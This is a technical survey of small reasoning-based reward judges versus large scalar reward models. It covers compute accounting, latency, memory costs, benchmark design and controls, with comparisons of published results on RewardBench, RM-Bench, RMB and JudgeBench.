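# Small reasoning judges against much larger reward models at equal compute

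## How reward models judge, and how to count what a judgment costs

A reward model is a machine-learning model that scores another model's output. Developers of large language models use reward models mostly in reinforcement learning from human feedback, where the language model writes answers, the reward model scores them, and an algorithm adjusts the language model to make high-scoring answers more likely. *Performance Foundations of Parallel & Distributed Reasoning Language Models* (2026) describes these scores as the main signal for aligning the model under training. After training, a system can draw N answers to a question and keep the highest-scoring one, a method called best-of-N. Researchers also use reward models in place of human graders to compare chatbots.

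The earliest reward models for language models returned only a number. Many newer ones first write out an assessment in words, and several papers report that a mid-sized model working this way grades as well as a reward model many times its size. *Inference-Time Scaling for Generalist Reward Modeling* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2025), for instance, compares a judge with 27 billion parameters (27B) with one that has 671 billion. Parameters are the learned numbers inside a model, and their count is the usual measure of its size. But writing takes computation, and a small model that writes a lot can use more of it than a large model that writes nothing. A claim that the small judge is more efficient therefore requires counting the computation each judge uses.

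### From a prompt and two responses to a preference

A language model reads text as tokens, which are words or fragments of words, and its last layer predicts the next token. A scalar reward model has a different last layer, one that returns a single score after the model has read a prompt and a response once. Montgomery, Tan and colleagues (2025), in *Budget-Aware Test-Time Scaling via Discriminative Verification*, built one from a 1.5B language model by swapping the output layer for a small two-layer "value head" and training it on maths solutions already marked right or wrong. (Papers on maths often call such a model a discriminative verifier.) Their training objective rests on the Bradley–Terry model of paired comparisons, which turns two scores into a probability:

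P(A beats B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(r_A − r_B))

Training pushes the scores of good and bad responses apart. To choose between two responses, the finished model reads the prompt once with response A and once with response B, and the response with the higher score wins. If A scores one point higher, it has a 73% chance of being the better response, and if it scores two points higher, the chance is 88%. As Wang, Zeng and colleagues (2025) point out in *RLBFF*, a score such as −14.5 is meaningful only relative to the scores of other responses to the same prompt.

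A judge, or generative reward model, keeps the ordinary output layer and gives its verdict as text. An answer-only judge writes the verdict at once, such as "A" or a mark out of ten, while a reasoning judge writes out its reasoning first. Either kind can work pairwise, reading both responses and picking the better one, or pointwise, giving each response its own mark. Liu and colleagues' judge reads the responses together, writes down the criteria that seem to matter for the prompt, criticises each response against them, and ends with a mark from 1 to 10 for each. *When To Solve, When To Verify* (Singhi, Bansal and colleagues, 2025) uses a judge that reads one maths solution at a time, checks it step by step and finishes with "Yes" or "No". The score is the probability that the model assigns to "Yes".

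Whether written reasoning is worth the extra compute depends on the task. Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Reasoning Is Not Free*, ran the same small Qwen3 models as judges with reasoning switched on and off. Reasoning helped most in maths and coding, but it helped little on safety and knowledge questions and sometimes hurt. *Are We on the Right Way to Assessing LLM-as-a-Judge?* (2025) found that judges were generally less reliable on easy comparisons when their explanations were removed. On hard comparisons, weaker models often got much worse without explanations, while a few of the strongest held steady or improved slightly.

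### Why repeated sampling helps a judge

A language model usually picks each token at random, in proportion to the probabilities it has computed, so two runs of a reasoning judge on the same item can follow different arguments and reach different verdicts. Voting@k means drawing k judgments of one item and combining them, either by counting verdicts or by summing marks. Suppose a judge is right 70% of the time on an item and its samples are independent. The majority of three is then right with probability 0.7³ + 3 × 0.7² × 0.3, or 78%. If the judge is right only 40% of the time, the majority is right 35% of the time, so voting makes errors more likely on items the judge usually gets wrong. Summing marks can also separate responses that a single mark would leave tied, because eight marks from 1 to 10 give a total between 8 and 80.

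A scalar reward model returns the same score each time it reads the same text, so the average of eight runs equals the first run. Hybrids that write a critique and then compute a numerical score from it gain little from repeated sampling. Liu and colleagues found that eight samples raised one such model's average over their benchmarks by 0.3 points, because the scores hardly changed even when the critiques did.

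Their own judge gained more from voting, but the size of the gain depends on the baseline. A single random sample averaged 67.9, a vote over eight samples 70.6, and a vote over thirty-two 71.0. One judgment scored 69.9 when the model always took its most probable token instead of sampling at random. About two of the 2.7 points gained from eight votes therefore only made up for the loss from random sampling.

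### The cost rule

The standard unit of computing work is the FLOP, one arithmetic operation on floating-point numbers. *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues, 2020) gave the estimate that most later papers use. A model with N parameters performs about 2N FLOPs per token, because each parameter takes part in one multiplication and one addition. Attention, the mechanism by which each token draws on earlier ones, adds to this. In models with the paper's standard proportions, it adds a fraction of roughly n / 12d, where n is the length of the text in tokens and d is the width of the model's internal representation. For a width of 4,096, common among 8B models, and a text of 4,096 tokens, this is about 8%, small enough to leave out of a first estimate.

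The rule applies to both input and output tokens. The model first processes all the input tokens in parallel (prefill), then generates output tokens one at a time (decoding). Each output token adds another 2N to the compute. *Beyond Repeated Sampling* (2026) therefore gives the compute for one generation as 2N × (input tokens + output tokens). Some papers count only output tokens, including one by Singhi and colleagues. This does little harm in their study because every method they compare generates long outputs. But an output-only count would put the compute for a scalar reward model at zero, because it generates no tokens.

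Several choices then change the bill.

A scalar model reads the prompt twice, once with each response, while a pairwise judge reads it once, along with both responses and a set of instructions. When the prompt is long and the responses are short, the judge reads less text than the scalar model.

Pairwise judges tend to favour a response because of its position in the pair. *Explicit Reasoning Makes Better Judges* (Jayarao, Gupta and colleagues, 2025) tested judges on every pair in both orders. A 4B model gave consistent verdicts in about 83% of cases without reasoning and about 91% with it. Running both orders doubles the compute. A scalar model that scores each response separately doesn't need the second run.

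A model can cache its intermediate results for text it has already read and reuse them. With a cache, a model that samples a judgment eight times reads the text once and writes eight times, whereas without one it also has to read the text eight times. Jayarao and colleagues list voting over answer-only verdicts at exactly 3.00 times the compute of a single verdict, which is what three samples take when the model rereads the text for each. Since an answer-only judge writes almost nothing, a cache would have removed most of that increase.

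Mixture-of-experts models are divided into many blocks, of which only a few process any given token. The N in the rule is therefore the number of active parameters, those used for each token, rather than the total. *Kinetics* (Sadhukhan, Chen and colleagues, 2025) puts the compute saving in recent designs at a factor of 10 to 20 for the layers that hold most of the parameters. At that rate, a 671B mixture-of-experts model uses about as much compute per token as a 34B to 67B dense model, which uses all its parameters for every token. The ratio of two models' total parameters can therefore overstate the ratio of their compute per token by a factor of more than ten.

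### A worked example

For a prompt of 400 tokens and two responses of 600 tokens each, each scalar model reads 2 × (400 + 600) = 2,000 tokens. The judge reads 1,800 tokens (the prompt, both responses and 200 tokens of instructions) and writes 1,000 tokens of reasoning and verdict per sample.

| Method | Tokens processed | FLOPs per judgment (trillions) | Relative to the 70B scalar model |
|---|---|---|---|
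| 8B answer-only judge | about 1,800 | 29 | 0.10 |
| 8B scalar model | 2,000 | 32 | 0.11 |
| 8B reasoning judge, one sample | 2,800 | 45 | 0.16 |
| 8B reasoning judge, one sample in each order | 5,600 | 90 | 0.32 |
| 8B reasoning judge, eight samples, input cached | 9,800 | 157 | 0.56 |
| 70B scalar model | 2,000 | 280 | 1.00 |
| 8B reasoning judge, eight samples in each order, input cached | 19,600 | 314 | 1.12 |
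| 8B reasoning judge, eight samples, no cache | 22,400 | 358 | 1.28 |

One sample of reasoning takes only 1.4 times as much compute as the 8B scalar model, because most of the compute goes to reading the input. Jayarao and colleagues found ratios of the same order in tests on small Qwen3 models, where reasoning took between 1.3 and 4.3 times as much compute as an answer-only verdict, with the highest ratio in the reasoning category. Adding seven solved examples to the prompt of an answer-only judge, a common low-effort way to improve one, took about 7 to 10 times as much.

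Against the 70B model the small judge has room to spare, but not without limit. It stays cheaper as long as

tokens read + k × tokens written < (N_scalar / N_judge) × tokens the scalar model reads

With these numbers the right-hand side is 8.75 × 2,000 = 17,500 tokens, which leaves 15,700 for writing, enough for one very long deliberation or eight of under 2,000 tokens each. For a 32B judge, the size ratio falls to about 2.2 and the writing allowance to about 2,600 tokens, enough for only two samples of the length assumed here. Voting over eight samples can therefore use less compute than the larger reward model when the judge is 8B, but far more when it is 32B.

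Published compute ratios need to be broken down in the same way. Montgomery and colleagues report that checking 32 maths solutions took 4.1 × 10¹⁴ FLOPs with their scalar model and 3.1 × 10¹⁶ with a reasoning judge that checked each solution once, nearly 76 times as many. The scalar model had 1.5B parameters and the judge had 32B, so size alone accounts for a factor of about 21. The judge's written reasoning accounts for most of the remaining factor of about 3.5.

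### What FLOPs leave out

*Latency.* Leaving out waiting time favours the reasoning judge, often by a wide margin. To write one token, a chip must fetch all the model's active parameters from memory. For the simplest case, a dense model on one chip, Erdil (2025), in *Inference economics of language models*, models the time per token as the larger of the time to fetch the parameters and the time to do the arithmetic. An Nvidia H100 fetches roughly 3.35 trillion bytes a second and performs about 10¹⁵ operations a second. An 8B model at two bytes per parameter takes up 16 billion bytes, so each written token takes at least 4.8 milliseconds and the judge's 1,000 tokens take nearly five seconds. The 70B scalar model uses six times the FLOPs, but its whole judgment needs only about 0.3 seconds of one chip's arithmetic.

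Montgomery and colleagues' timings support this. On a single H100, their scalar model checked 32 solutions in 1.66 seconds, while the reasoning judge, checking each solution twice, took 3,424 seconds. The judge therefore took about 2,060 times as long, though it used about 150 times as many FLOPs for the same work.

The penalty shrinks when a server handles many requests together, because it fetches the parameters once for all of them. In Erdil's formula, arithmetic and fetching parameters take equal time at a batch of p × C / (2B) requests, where p is the number of bytes per parameter, C the operations per second and B the bytes fetched per second. On an H100 that is about 300 requests. A developer grading millions of answers overnight can fill such batches, so FLOPs are a fair guide to cost for that work, but not for someone waiting for a single verdict, who can't fill them. Batching also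 makes parallel votes quick. Liu and colleagues concede that judges are far less efficient than scalar models of the same size, but note that drawing eight samples in parallel takes little longer than drawing one.

*Memory traffic in long outputs.* For every new token, the hardware must also read the stored results for earlier tokens from memory. A larger batch does not spread this traffic, because each request has its own stored results. Sadhukhan and colleagues convert the traffic into equivalent FLOPs and find that beyond about 4,096 written tokens, attention takes 10 to 1,000 times as much compute as the work on parameters. The effect is greatest for small models. Qwen3-0.6B needs 3.5 gigabytes to store the results for 32,000 tokens, nearly three times the size of the model, while Qwen3-32B, with over fifty times the parameters, needs only 8 gigabytes. They conclude that FLOP counts overstate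 the efficiency of small models that write at length, and that in the Qwen3 family it is better to move up to about 14B before using more compute for longer reasoning or more samples. They tested models on solving maths and coding problems, not judging answers, so the threshold may not carry over exactly, but the mechanism does because a judge's output passes through the same hardware.

*Memory for weights.* Leaving memory out of the count favours the large model. At two bytes per parameter, an 8B judge occupies 16 gigabytes and fits on one chip, while a 70B model occupies 140 gigabytes and needs at least two H100s. A mixture-of-experts model saves arithmetic but must still hold every expert in memory, so one with 671B parameters occupies about 1.3 terabytes. Memory alone can determine which models a laboratory with a single machine can use.

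Token prices do not rise in proportion to model size. Erdil cites 2024 rates of 20 cents per million tokens for Llama 3 8B and 90 cents for Llama 3 70B, which is 4.5 times the price for a model almost nine times as large. If a provider charged those rates for every token read or written, a thousand judgments from the worked example would cost $1.80 with the 70B scalar model, $0.56 with one sample from the 8B judge and $1.96 with eight cached samples. The eight samples therefore cost slightly more than the large model's judgment, although they used little more than half as many FLOPs.

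Per-judgment FLOPs ignore training, and including it could favor either the small reasoning judge or the larger reward model. Under Kaplan and colleagues' rule, training takes about 6N FLOPs per token, so a 70B model needs almost nine times as many per token as an 8B one. But reinforcement learning makes a reasoning judge write several judgments of each training item. Liu and colleagues trained their 27B judge for 34.8 hours on 128 A100 chips, or about 4,450 chip-hours. Training compute becomes negligible when spread over enough judgments, but it may be the larger part of the total for a model that grades only one experiment.

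### The benchmarks

Seven benchmarks supply most of the accuracy figures in this literature.

- RewardBench presents a prompt with a better and a worse response, in four categories: chat, difficult chat ("Chat Hard"), safety and reasoning. The reasoning category consists mainly of maths solutions.
- RewardBench 2 is its harder successor from 2025. Most items ask for the one good response among four, so guessing scores 25% and not 50%. Some papers, Zhang and colleagues' among them, break the items up into pairs.
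- RM-Bench tests whether a model notices small errors of substance and ignores differences of style such as length and formatting.
- JudgeBench pairs a correct and an incorrect response to hard questions of knowledge, reasoning, maths and coding. A pairwise judge gets credit only if it picks the right response in both orders. Wang and colleagues observe that JudgeBench and RM-Bench test mostly correctness and say little about qualities such as clarity.
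- PPE has two halves: one records the preferences of members of the public between chatbot answers, and the other holds responses to maths, science, coding and instruction-following tasks whose correctness a program can check.
- RMB covers helpfulness and harmlessness, partly in pairs and partly in larger sets, where a model scores only if it identifies the best response of the set.
- ProcessBench gives a model a step-by-step maths solution and asks for the first wrong step, or for confirmation that there is none.

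### Four controls

A fair test of a small reasoning judge against a large scalar model has to hold four things steady, or at least report them.

The first measure is compute. A compute-matched comparison gives both methods the same total FLOPs or plots accuracy against FLOPs for both. This matters because, as Singhi and colleagues show, a method can look efficient at a fixed number of candidate solutions but lose that advantage once the compute used to check them is counted.

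The choice of benchmark can reverse a result. Liu and colleagues trained a scalar model and a reasoning judge from the same 27B base model on compatible data. The scalar model won by 66.7 to 59.8 on the correctness half of PPE, but the judge won by 69.0 to 57.9 on RMB. An average over several benchmarks therefore depends on how many of them favor each type of model.

Training recipe is the control most often missing from comparisons across published models, which differ in base model, data and method as well as size. The recipe can differ even within one paper. Liu and colleagues gave their 27B judge a full course of reinforcement learning, but they lacked the resources to do the same for their larger versions, which they trained on 50,000 filtered examples without reinforcement learning. A comparison between those models therefore reflects differences in recipe as well as size.

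The last control is for overlap between training and test data. A judge usually scores higher on in-distribution tests, whose items resemble its training data, than on others. Montgomery and colleagues dropped any training problem whose wording closely matched a test problem, but this doesn't remove subtler overlap. For example, Liu and colleagues' training data included preference pairs built from the training set of MATH, a collection of competition problems that RewardBench's reasoning category also draws on. When they removed those pairs and retrained, the 27B judge's RewardBench score fell from 86.0 to 83.0 and a 16B version's from 82.9 to 77.4. Overlap cannot fully explain the drop, since the 27B judge lost 7.9 points on Chat Hard and only 1.3 on reasoning. Still, the 27B judge's three-point drop is as large as many of the margins by which small judges beat large reward models.

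## Reasoning judges of 7B to 32B against 70B scalar models, and how the benchmark decides the winner

Liu and colleagues' 27B judge did best when it voted over many samples per item, while most of the reasoning judges that followed in 2025 rely on one longer judgment. The large model they are usually compared with is INF-ORM-Llama3.1-70B (INF-ORM below), a scalar reward model based on Meta's Llama 3.1 70B.

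The judges are all trained in much the same way. Each training example is a prompt with two responses, one of them labelled as better. The judge writes several judgments of the pair, and those that pick the better response earn a higher reward. The algorithm, group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), then makes the text of judgments with above-average rewards more likely. The reward depends only on the verdict, so the reasoning before it can take any form.

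### Four judges and the models they beat

Chen, Li and colleagues (2025), in *RM-R1*, trained judges with 7B, 14B and 32B parameters. The judge first classifies the task. If it involves maths, code or specialist knowledge, the judge solves it and checks both responses against its own solution. Otherwise it writes a weighted list of criteria and compares the responses on those. A correct verdict earns +1 and a wrong one −1. Some of the judges started from ordinary Qwen2.5 chat models, which first learned to imitate about 8,700 judgments by stronger models such as OpenAI's o3. The others started from Qwen models that DeepSeek had already taught to reason using 800,000 examples.

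The best 32B version averaged 81.5 over RewardBench, RM-Bench and RMB, 2.7 points above INF-ORM's 78.8. The best 14B version led INF-ORM by 0.8 points, and the two 7B versions trailed it by 4.9 and 9.6. In their abstract, Chen and colleagues claim to beat larger models by "up to 4.9%", which matches the relative gain over GPT-4o, from 77.7 to 81.5. The relative gain over INF-ORM is 3.4%.

*Think Twice* (Jiao, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) reports a wider margin with branch-and-rethink (BR-RM), a method that splits the judgment into two passes. In the first pass, the judge picks the one to three qualities that matter most for the item, such as factual accuracy or working code, and notes suspected problems. In the second, it rereads the responses with those notes and decides. The reward is 0 for a right verdict and negative for a wrong one, with a much heavier penalty for breaking the two-part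 format. The 8B judge averaged 82.6 and the 14B judge 84.2, which are 3.8 and 5.4 points above INF-ORM. Versions of the 14B judge with three or four passes did worse than the one with two.

Guo, Chi and colleagues (2025), in *Reward Reasoning Model*, trained 7B and 32B judges (RRM) on about 420,000 pairs, again with rewards of +1 and −1. They did not test against INF-ORM. The only scalar model of about that size in their comparison is a 72B model that scores maths solutions step by step. Given eight solutions to a problem from MATH, RRM-32B chose a correct one 90.4% of the time, RRM-7B 88.7% and the 72B model 88.5%.

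The judges chose the best of eight solutions by knockout tournament, which takes seven comparisons. Their scores match those from the runs with eight votes per comparison. That makes 56 written judgments per problem, while the 72B model reads eight solutions. With one vote per comparison, RRM-32B still beats the 72B model, at 90.0%, but RRM-7B drops to 88.2% and loses to it. Guo and colleagues cap each output at 8,192 tokens but give no average length, so we cannot compare the models at equal compute.

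*J1* (Whitehouse, Wang and colleagues, 2025) trained 8B and 70B judges on 22,000 synthetic pairs. By the end of training, most of the 8B pairwise judges wrote about 500 tokens. The 8B judge scored 59.8 on PPE, 4.2 points above Skywork-Reward-Gemma-2-27B, a 27B scalar model. But the Skywork model is a weak baseline on PPE. It picked the right response in 46.2% of the MATH pairs and 44.7% of the pairs from GPQA, a set of hard science questions, which is worse than guessing. A 27B scalar model that Liu and colleagues built for comparison (67.5) and the 8B scalar model ArmoRM (60.9) both scored higher than the 8B judge.

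On an input of 1,000 tokens, one J1-8B judgment takes about 24 trillion FLOPs and one from a 27B scalar model takes about 54 trillion. Voting over 32 samples raised J1-8B's PPE score by 1.5 points, but it would raise the compute to about 272 trillion FLOPs even with the input cached, five times the scalar model's.

Whitehouse and colleagues also compare J1-70B with DeepSeek-R1, which has 671B parameters. J1-70B scored higher on RewardBench (93.3 against 90.6) and lower on RM-Bench (82.7 against 88.6). R1 is a mixture-of-experts model with 37B active parameters, so J1-70B uses more compute per token.

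### The same nine models in four orders

Jiao and colleagues list scores on the same three benchmarks for INF-ORM, several other scalar models and most of the judges above. J1 has no RMB score. The table shows each model's score, with its rank among the nine in brackets.

| Model | Type | RewardBench | RM-Bench | RMB | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BR-RM 14B | judge | 92.1 (4) | 85.9 (1) | 74.7 (1) | 84.2 (1) |
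| BR-RM 8B | judge | 91.0 (8) | 85.0 (2) | 71.8 (3) | 82.6 (2) |
| RRM-32B | judge | 91.2 (7) | 84.0 (3) | 70.0 (5) | 81.7 (3) |
| RM-R1 32B, from DeepSeek's reasoning model | judge | 90.9 (9) | 83.9 (4) | 69.8 (7) | 81.5 (4) |
| RM-R1 32B, from the Qwen2.5 chat model | judge | 91.4 (6) | 79.1 (5) | 73.0 (2) | 81.2 (5) |
| INF-ORM-Llama3.1-70B | scalar | 95.1 (1) | 70.9 (6) | 70.5 (4) | 78.8 (6) |
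| Skywork-Reward-Llama-3.1-8B | scalar | 92.5 (3) | 70.1 (7) | 69.3 (8) | 77.3 (7) |
| Nemotron-4-340B-Reward | scalar | 92.0 (5) | 69.5 (8) | 69.9 (6) | 77.1 (8) |
| Skywork-Reward-Gemma-2-27B | scalar | 93.8 (2) | 67.3 (9) | 60.2 (9) | 73.8 (9) |

Ranking the models by average score gives the same order as ranking them by RM-Bench alone. RM-Bench scores span 18.6 points here and RewardBench scores only 4.2, so RewardBench barely affects the order in a plain average. Averaging the ranks instead of the scores would put INF-ORM second, behind BR-RM 14B and ahead of every 32B judge.

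The 32B version of RM-R1 leads INF-ORM by 2.7 points on average, but the lead comes entirely from RM-Bench, where it wins by 13.0 points. It loses by 4.2 points on RewardBench and by 0.7 on RMB.

Maths accounts for half of that RM-Bench lead. The benchmark gives equal weight to chat, maths, code and safety, and this RM-R1 model leads INF-ORM by 26.2 points in maths, 17.3 in code, 7.9 in chat and 0.6 in safety. The pattern suits a judge that solves the problem before looking at the responses. Style accounts for much of the rest. RM-Bench pairs good and bad responses in plainer and more elaborate versions. On easy items the better response is also the more elaborate one, and on hard items the worse response is. Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Fast-Slow Thinking RM*, list INF-ORM at 91.8% on the easy items and 44.8% on the hard ones, so when style and substance conflict it picks the wrong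 response more often than not. RM-R1 32B gets 89.5% and 76.7%. (Their table prints the 14B and 32B rows under each other's names.)

RewardBench has the opposite weakness. Wu and colleagues point out that in its maths items the better response often puts the final result in a box, while the worse one puts it after the heading "# Answer", so a model can score well by learning the format. INF-ORM scores 99.1 in RewardBench's reasoning category and 65.6 on RM-Bench's maths. The two tests differ in difficulty as well as format, but the gap is so large that it is hard to treat the higher score as a measure of skill at checking mathematics.

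The top of the RewardBench ranking also no longer reflects general ability. *R3* (2025) reports a score of 91.8 for both OpenAI's o4-mini and GPT-5 mini, 3.3 points below INF-ORM. About 70% of that gap comes from Chat Hard, where they score about 82 and INF-ORM scores 91.0. The scores alone don't show whether Chat Hard measures a real skill that INF-ORM has and the reasoning models lack, or rewards agreement with the habits of one set of annotators.

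RMB, which covers 49 everyday scenarios, gives the least clear result of the three benchmarks. Excluding the 27B Skywork model, the other eight models score within 5.4 points of each other, with INF-ORM in the middle. One of the two 32B RM-R1 models scores higher than INF-ORM and the other lower, although both had the same final training stage.

### Scores that move between papers

Jiao and colleagues ran RRM-32B on RM-Bench themselves and report a score of 84.0. *Outcome Accuracy is Not Enough* (Wang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) lists 73.1 for the same model, a figure taken from another paper. Replacing 84.0 with 73.1 would lower RRM-32B's average to 78.1, below INF-ORM's. Differences in settings such as the prompt or the output limit could explain the gap, though neither paper discusses it. The 11-point gap is larger than any model's average lead over INF-ORM, which should lower confidence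 in rankings that combine scores from several papers.

On JudgeBench, the winner depends on the scoring rule. J1-70B picks the right response 68.9% of the time with the two responses in one order and 72.6% with them reversed, but it is right in both orders for 60.0% of pairs. Order cannot affect INF-ORM, which Wu and colleagues list at 70.2%. J1-70B loses to INF-ORM by about ten points if it must be right in both orders, and wins by about half a point if each order counts separately. Wu and colleagues' table uses the both-orders figure for J1, but their own models' scores probably count each order separately, since their error analysis covers 700 JudgeBench items, twice the benchmark's 350 pairs.

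Position matters less for judges that score one response at a time. Whitehouse and colleagues trained an 8B judge of this kind on the same data. It scored 57.7 on JudgeBench under the strict rule, compared with 42.0 for their main pairwise 8B judge. The single-response judge gave both responses the same score in 8% of cases.

### One 32B judgment against one 70B score

The earlier rule of 2N FLOPs for every token read or written gives a rough compute estimate once the input length is known. Wu and colleagues report average inputs of 599 tokens for RewardBench, 1,006 for RM-Bench and 1,660 for JudgeBench, counting the prompt, both responses and the instructions. The estimate below assumes that the scalar model reads the same total number of tokens.

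On an average RM-Bench item, the 70B scalar model uses 2 × 70 billion parameters × 1,006 tokens, or 141 trillion FLOPs. A 32B judge uses 64 trillion to read the item and another 64 trillion for every 1,000 tokens it writes. The two models use equal compute when the judge writes about 1,200 tokens. They are equal at about 710 tokens on RewardBench, where the inputs are shorter, and at about 1,970 on JudgeBench.

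On RM-Bench, the 32B judge uses 0.9 times as much compute as the scalar model when it writes 1,000 tokens, 2.3 times as much at 4,000 tokens, and 4.2 times as much at RRM's limit of 8,192. Sixteen votes of 1,000 tokens each, with the input cached, use 7.7 times as much. On RewardBench, Guo and colleagues raised RRM-32B's score from 91.2 to 91.9 by using sixteen votes.

Timings by Jiao and colleagues narrow the range for one judge, the RM-R1 32B model that started from the Qwen2.5 chat model. It took 10.3 seconds per judgment on two H100 chips. Suppose the chips handled one request at a time and stored the model at two bytes per parameter, or 64 billion bytes in total. Two H100s read about 6.7 trillion bytes a second from memory, so each written token took at least 9.6 milliseconds, and the judge wrote at most about 1,080 tokens. It therefore used at most about 133 trillion FLOPs for an RM-Bench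 item, slightly below INF-ORM's 141 trillion. For this model, the claim of a better average at no more compute looks sound. The estimate does not apply to the RM-R1 model that started from DeepSeek's reasoning model, which Jiao and colleagues did not time.

The same reasoning favours BR-RM 8B more clearly. It took 9.5 seconds, long enough to write at most about 4,000 tokens. With the compute INF-ORM uses on an RM-Bench item, an 8B model could process about 8,800 tokens, so after writing 4,000 it could still read the item twice and reread up to 2,800 tokens of first-pass notes. BR-RM 14B took 15.9 seconds, long enough to write at most 3,800 tokens, and INF-ORM's compute would let it read and write about 5,000 tokens in total. If it wrote all 3,800, it would use roughly as much compute as INF-ORM after reading the item once, and the second reading would put it above INF-ORM.

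INF-ORM took 0.25 seconds, so the three judges took between 38 and 64 times as long to reach a verdict, though they may have used about as many FLOPs or fewer. Jiao and colleagues argue that the delay matters less in reinforcement learning, where systems can grade responses in the background while other parts of the training run continue.

Small judges also do well against large judges. On three parts of PPE, Guo and colleagues' RRM-32B scored 80.7 with one sample, and J1-70B scored 78.2 with 32 samples. On a 1,000-token input, J1-70B would have to write only about 100 tokens per sample to match RRM-32B's compute, even if RRM-32B used its full 8,192-token allowance. This is strong evidence that a smaller judge can score higher with less compute, but it doesn't show that size is irrelevant, because RRM was trained on 420,000 pairs and J1 on 22,000.

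### How much of the lead comes from reasoning

A judge can beat a 70B scalar model because it reasons, or because it has a better base model, better training data or a better way of reading the pair of responses. Comparing the judge with an answer-only version of itself helps separate these explanations.

Chen and colleagues trained a version of their Qwen2.5 32B model on the full data to give its verdict without reasoning first. It averaged 77.4, against 81.2 for the version that reasons. Reasoning added 0.5 points on RewardBench, 3.7 on RM-Bench and 7.1 on RMB. But the answer-only version already beat INF-ORM on RM-Bench, by 75.4 to 70.9, with less than half the compute. More than half of the reasoning version's 8.2-point lead over INF-ORM on that benchmark therefore didn't require written reasoning.

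The training methods differed too, since the reasoning version also learned from stronger models' judgments and from reinforcement learning. A smaller run on about 9,000 examples reduces that difference. Training the model to imitate full judgments gave an average score of 79.2, compared with 76.6 for verdicts alone, which suggests that the reasoning text itself has some value.

Guo and colleagues ran a similar control with the same base model and data. Their answer-only 32B judge scored 90.4 on RewardBench, 0.8 points below the reasoning version. The differences were larger in two categories, where reasoning raised the Reasoning score from 90.9 to 98.3 but lowered the Chat Hard score from 85.1 to 81.1.

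Wu and colleagues' 8B model can answer with or without reasoning. Without reasoning, it scored 81.5% on RM-Bench's hard items, compared with 44.8% for INF-ORM. Evidently, a judge doesn't have to write out its reasoning to resist being swayed by style. As a pairwise judge, the model sees both responses together, which may help. Its newer base model and different training data may also matter.

### A newer scalar model of 8B

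INF-ORM belongs to the generation of Llama 3.1, which Meta released in 2024. Skywork-Reward-V2-Qwen3-8B, a scalar model from 2025, is harder to beat. Wu and colleagues list it at 93.7 on RewardBench, 82.6 on RM-Bench and 73.4 on JudgeBench, an average of 83.2. The 4B version averages 81.4, and INF-ORM averages 79.7. The table with these averages gives INF-ORM 73.8 on RM-Bench, but their detailed results give 70.9.

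A scalar model with about a ninth of INF-ORM's parameters beats it by 3.5 points. Parameter count was therefore not what limited scalar models on RM-Bench, and a judge's win over INF-ORM does not by itself show that reasoning replaced parameters. Over RewardBench and RM-Bench alone, the newer 8B and 4B scalar models average 88.2 and 87.5, while the judges BR-RM 8B and the best RM-R1 32B model average 88.0 and 87.4. The 8B scalar model uses about 16 trillion FLOPs on an RM-Bench item, which is what the 32B judge uses to read the first quarter of the item.

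The judges keep one clear advantage. Wu and colleagues describe the newer Skywork models as trained on 20 million human-enhanced annotations, and they trained their own 8B judge on 20,000 pairs. Both started from Qwen3-8B. Without reasoning, Wu and colleagues' model averages 77.6 over the three benchmarks, and with reasoning it averages 84.2, slightly above the scalar model's 83.2. In this comparison, written reasoning does roughly the work of a thousand times more preference data. A developer with few labels might gladly pay for that at every judgment, while one who expects to grade billions of responses would probably prefer to pay for the data once. (Overlap between training pairs and test items could inflate the scores on both sides.)

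Claims made in 2026 still depend on the choice of opponents. In *RIGHTDIFF*, Chen, Huang and colleagues (2026) trained an 8B judge to list the differences between two responses before setting its criteria, and they say it surpasses all open-source reward models. It averages 81.1 over RewardBench and RM-Bench. Their main table leaves out INF-ORM, BR-RM and the newer Skywork models, which all average higher on those two tests. The largest scalar model in the table is SteerLM-RM-70B, at 70.7.

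### Judges that reason only when unsure

If reasoning helps on some items and wastes compute on others, a judge can save compute by reasoning selectively. Wu and colleagues built 4B and 8B judges that do this. Each judge reads the prompt and both responses, then computes the probabilities of "A" and "B" as its first token. They train this first-token prediction with a version of the Bradley–Terry objective, then use GRPO to train the same model to reason at length.

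Two numbers decide whether the first answer stands. One is the gap between the probabilities of A and B:

C_I = |P(A) − P(B)|

The second number, C_T, is the average of −log P over the 20 likeliest tokens other than A and B. It falls when the model gives substantial probability to one of those other tokens. If both numbers are below their thresholds, the system adds the word "tie" to the prompt and the model reasons before it answers, reusing the cached results of its first reading. Each threshold is the average of that number over the training items the model judged correctly.

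The 8B hybrid averaged 84.3, compared with 84.2 when it reasoned on every item, and used 22.5% fewer tokens. The token saving shrank as the items got harder, from 39.1% on RewardBench to 22.3% on RM-Bench and 6.2% on JudgeBench. On one A100, the average time per judgment fell from 26.1 seconds to 19.1. An immediate answer takes about 0.12 seconds.

A simpler rule that uses only the gap between A and B may be the better choice. On the 8B model, it saved an average of 41% of tokens and lowered accuracy by only 0.14 points compared with reasoning every time. The effect varied by benchmark, with accuracy falling 1.0 point on RM-Bench and rising 1.0 point on JudgeBench.

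The gain on JudgeBench is possible because reasoning sometimes turns a correct first answer into a wrong one. This happened to the 8B model in 18.1% of cases on that benchmark, while reasoning corrected a wrong first answer in 25.7%. Choosing the better of the two answers every time would score 90.3%, compared with the hybrid's 73.0%. The hybrid's rule catches most errors that reasoning would fix (it sent 1,459 of 1,523 such cases on to reasoning), but it has no way to stop reasoning from overturning a correct first answer.

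The 8B hybrid leads INF-ORM by 4.6 points, with a favourable FLOP count. Wu and colleagues limited evaluation to 8,192 tokens in total, which take an 8B model about 131 trillion FLOPs to process. INF-ORM needs 141 trillion for an average RM-Bench item and 232 trillion for an average JudgeBench item. On RewardBench, the judge uses less compute than INF-ORM if it stays below about 5,200 tokens. Against the 8B Skywork scalar model, the judge uses more compute and the result is much closer. The hybrid leads by 5.3 points on RM-Bench but trails by 1.7 on RewardBench and 0.4 on JudgeBench, so its 1.1-point average lead again comes from RM-Bench alone.

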